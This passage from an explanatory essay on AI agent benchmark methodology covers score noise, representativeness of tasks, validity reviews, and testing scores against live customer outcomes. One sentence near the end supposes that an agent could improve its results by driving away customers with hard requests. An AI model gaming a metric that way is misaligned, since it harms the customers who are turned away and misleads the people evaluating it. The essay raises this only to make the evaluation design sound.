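Tasks that both agents pass or both fail don't show which agent is better. If the agents were equally good, each of the other tasks would be like a coin toss. A split of 12 to 2 would then be unusual, while a split of 30 to 20 would be fairly common. So the ten-point lead is good evidence that A is better in the first case but not in the second.

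Readers who see only the two averages can't tell these cases apart, so developers should publish the result of every task. Paired comparisons remove much of the luck in task difficulty, but they can't correct a wrong answer key that penalises one agent more than another.

### How much do scores move by themselves?

*Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured how much results vary when a tester repeats a test exactly or changes only its wording. It used 150 BFCL tasks that require the right tool calls but no conversation. Three models attempted each task ten times at temperature zero.

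Across repeated runs, only one task changed between pass and fail for Llama 3.1 8B, three for Llama 3.3 70B and four for Gemini 3.5 Flash, or 0.7% to 2.7% of the tasks. The overall scores varied by a standard deviation of less than one point, while the sampling error for an 80% score on 150 tasks is about 3.3 points. Adding tasks would therefore have improved the precision of the scores far more than adding runs.

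Chen and colleagues then made small changes to the requests, such as removing extra spaces or adding a general instruction to use the tools. No model's average score differed by more than about two points between versions, but some tasks changed from pass to fail and others from fail to pass.

Their headline ratio, that rewording causes 11 to 58 times as much variation as rerunning, is probably too high because they appear to have divided the variation in single tasks by the variation in whole-test averages. In their more detailed figures, which allow a fairer comparison, switching between two wordings typically changed about 2.7% of verdicts for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.1% for a rerun. For Gemini, the figures were about 3.4% and 1.2%. For Llama 3.3 70B, both were about 1%.

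These results differ sharply from the 19-point range on LiveMCPBench, where agents work through longer tasks and a model judge rewrites the criteria each time. Chen and colleagues warn against applying their findings to long tasks. Testers therefore need to measure the variation in their own benchmark instead of using a figure from another one.

### Does the test resemble real use?

A benchmark with correct keys and thousands of tasks can still mislead a buyer if its tasks differ from those the product will face. τ-bench's airline test is an example, because an agent should refuse or change nothing in 38% of the tasks. Suppose agent A handles 95% of such requests correctly but only 40% of those that require action, while agent B handles 60% of both:

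| Share of requests that the agent should refuse | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 38%, as in the airline test | 61% | 60% |
| 5%, in an imaginary company | 43% | 60% |

The two agents look equally good on the test, but B would be much better for the company. Adding more tasks in the same proportions would only make the misleading result more precise. The company can correct the result if it knows its own mix of requests and the benchmark reports the two kinds of task separately.

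*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how well developers justify the conclusions they draw from scores. Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, 31.2% included a comparison with a more realistic setting, and only 16% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results.

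These percentages are approximate, because two experts who reviewed the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.52 after correcting for chance). The review covers only conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out many company benchmarks and everything newer. Even so, the percentages are low enough that moderate errors wouldn't change the main finding.

Bean and colleagues illustrate the problem with a school mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners choose numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on the exam doesn't predict how it would handle larger numbers. The questions and answers are sound, but it would be a mistake to treat the score as a measure of arithmetic in general.

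Using real requests helps, but developers still have to decide how to combine them. VitaBench bases its tasks on requests from Meituan's users and merges several requests into each task. The best model completed 48.3% of tasks within a single service, such as food delivery, but 30% of those that combined services. Which score is more relevant to a company depends on how often its customers make requests that involve several services.

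Another way to check a benchmark is to compare it with others. Tests of the same ability should give similar results (convergent validity), and tests of different abilities shouldn't agree too closely (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies both checks to 56 benchmarks. Princeton's overall reliability score does poorly on discriminant validity because it correlates so closely with accuracy.

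A score can also support one conclusion but not another. OpenRouter, a service that sends developers' requests to companies that host models, runs the airline tasks from *τ²-Bench* to compare those hosts. It deliberately chose an easier test so that differences in scores would reflect the hosts more than the models. GPT-5.1, a 2025 model, led on 20 November 2026 with 80%. The results may help OpenRouter choose a host, but they are a poor guide to which model is most capable.

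### From a score to a live product

The audits in this section compare official verdicts with expert judgment, corrected answer keys or repeated runs. These comparisons can show that a score is wrong, but not that a correct score predicts success in use. The most direct way to test that would be to check whether agents with higher scores also do better with real customers, which none of these audits does.

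The kettle shop could test the link between benchmark scores and customer outcomes by randomly assigning customers to several agents with different scores. Reviewers who didn't know which agent had handled a request would then check whether each customer got the right outcome. They would have to include customers who gave up, since an agent could otherwise improve its results by driving away people with difficult requests.

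The shop would need to try more than two or three agents. Its ranking would match the benchmark's by chance one time in six with three agents, but only one time in 120 with five. The shop would also need enough customer requests to rank the agents reliably, because sampling error affects live results too. At a 60% success rate, about 2,400 requests per agent would give a standard error of one percentage point.

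A cheaper option is to build a private test from a random sample of the shop's own past requests. The sample would have the right mix of refunds, complaints and forbidden requests. But the shop couldn't just replay the old conversations, because a new agent might ask a question that the original customer never answered. It would need a simulated customer to supply the missing replies, and staff would have to check that those replies were realistic.
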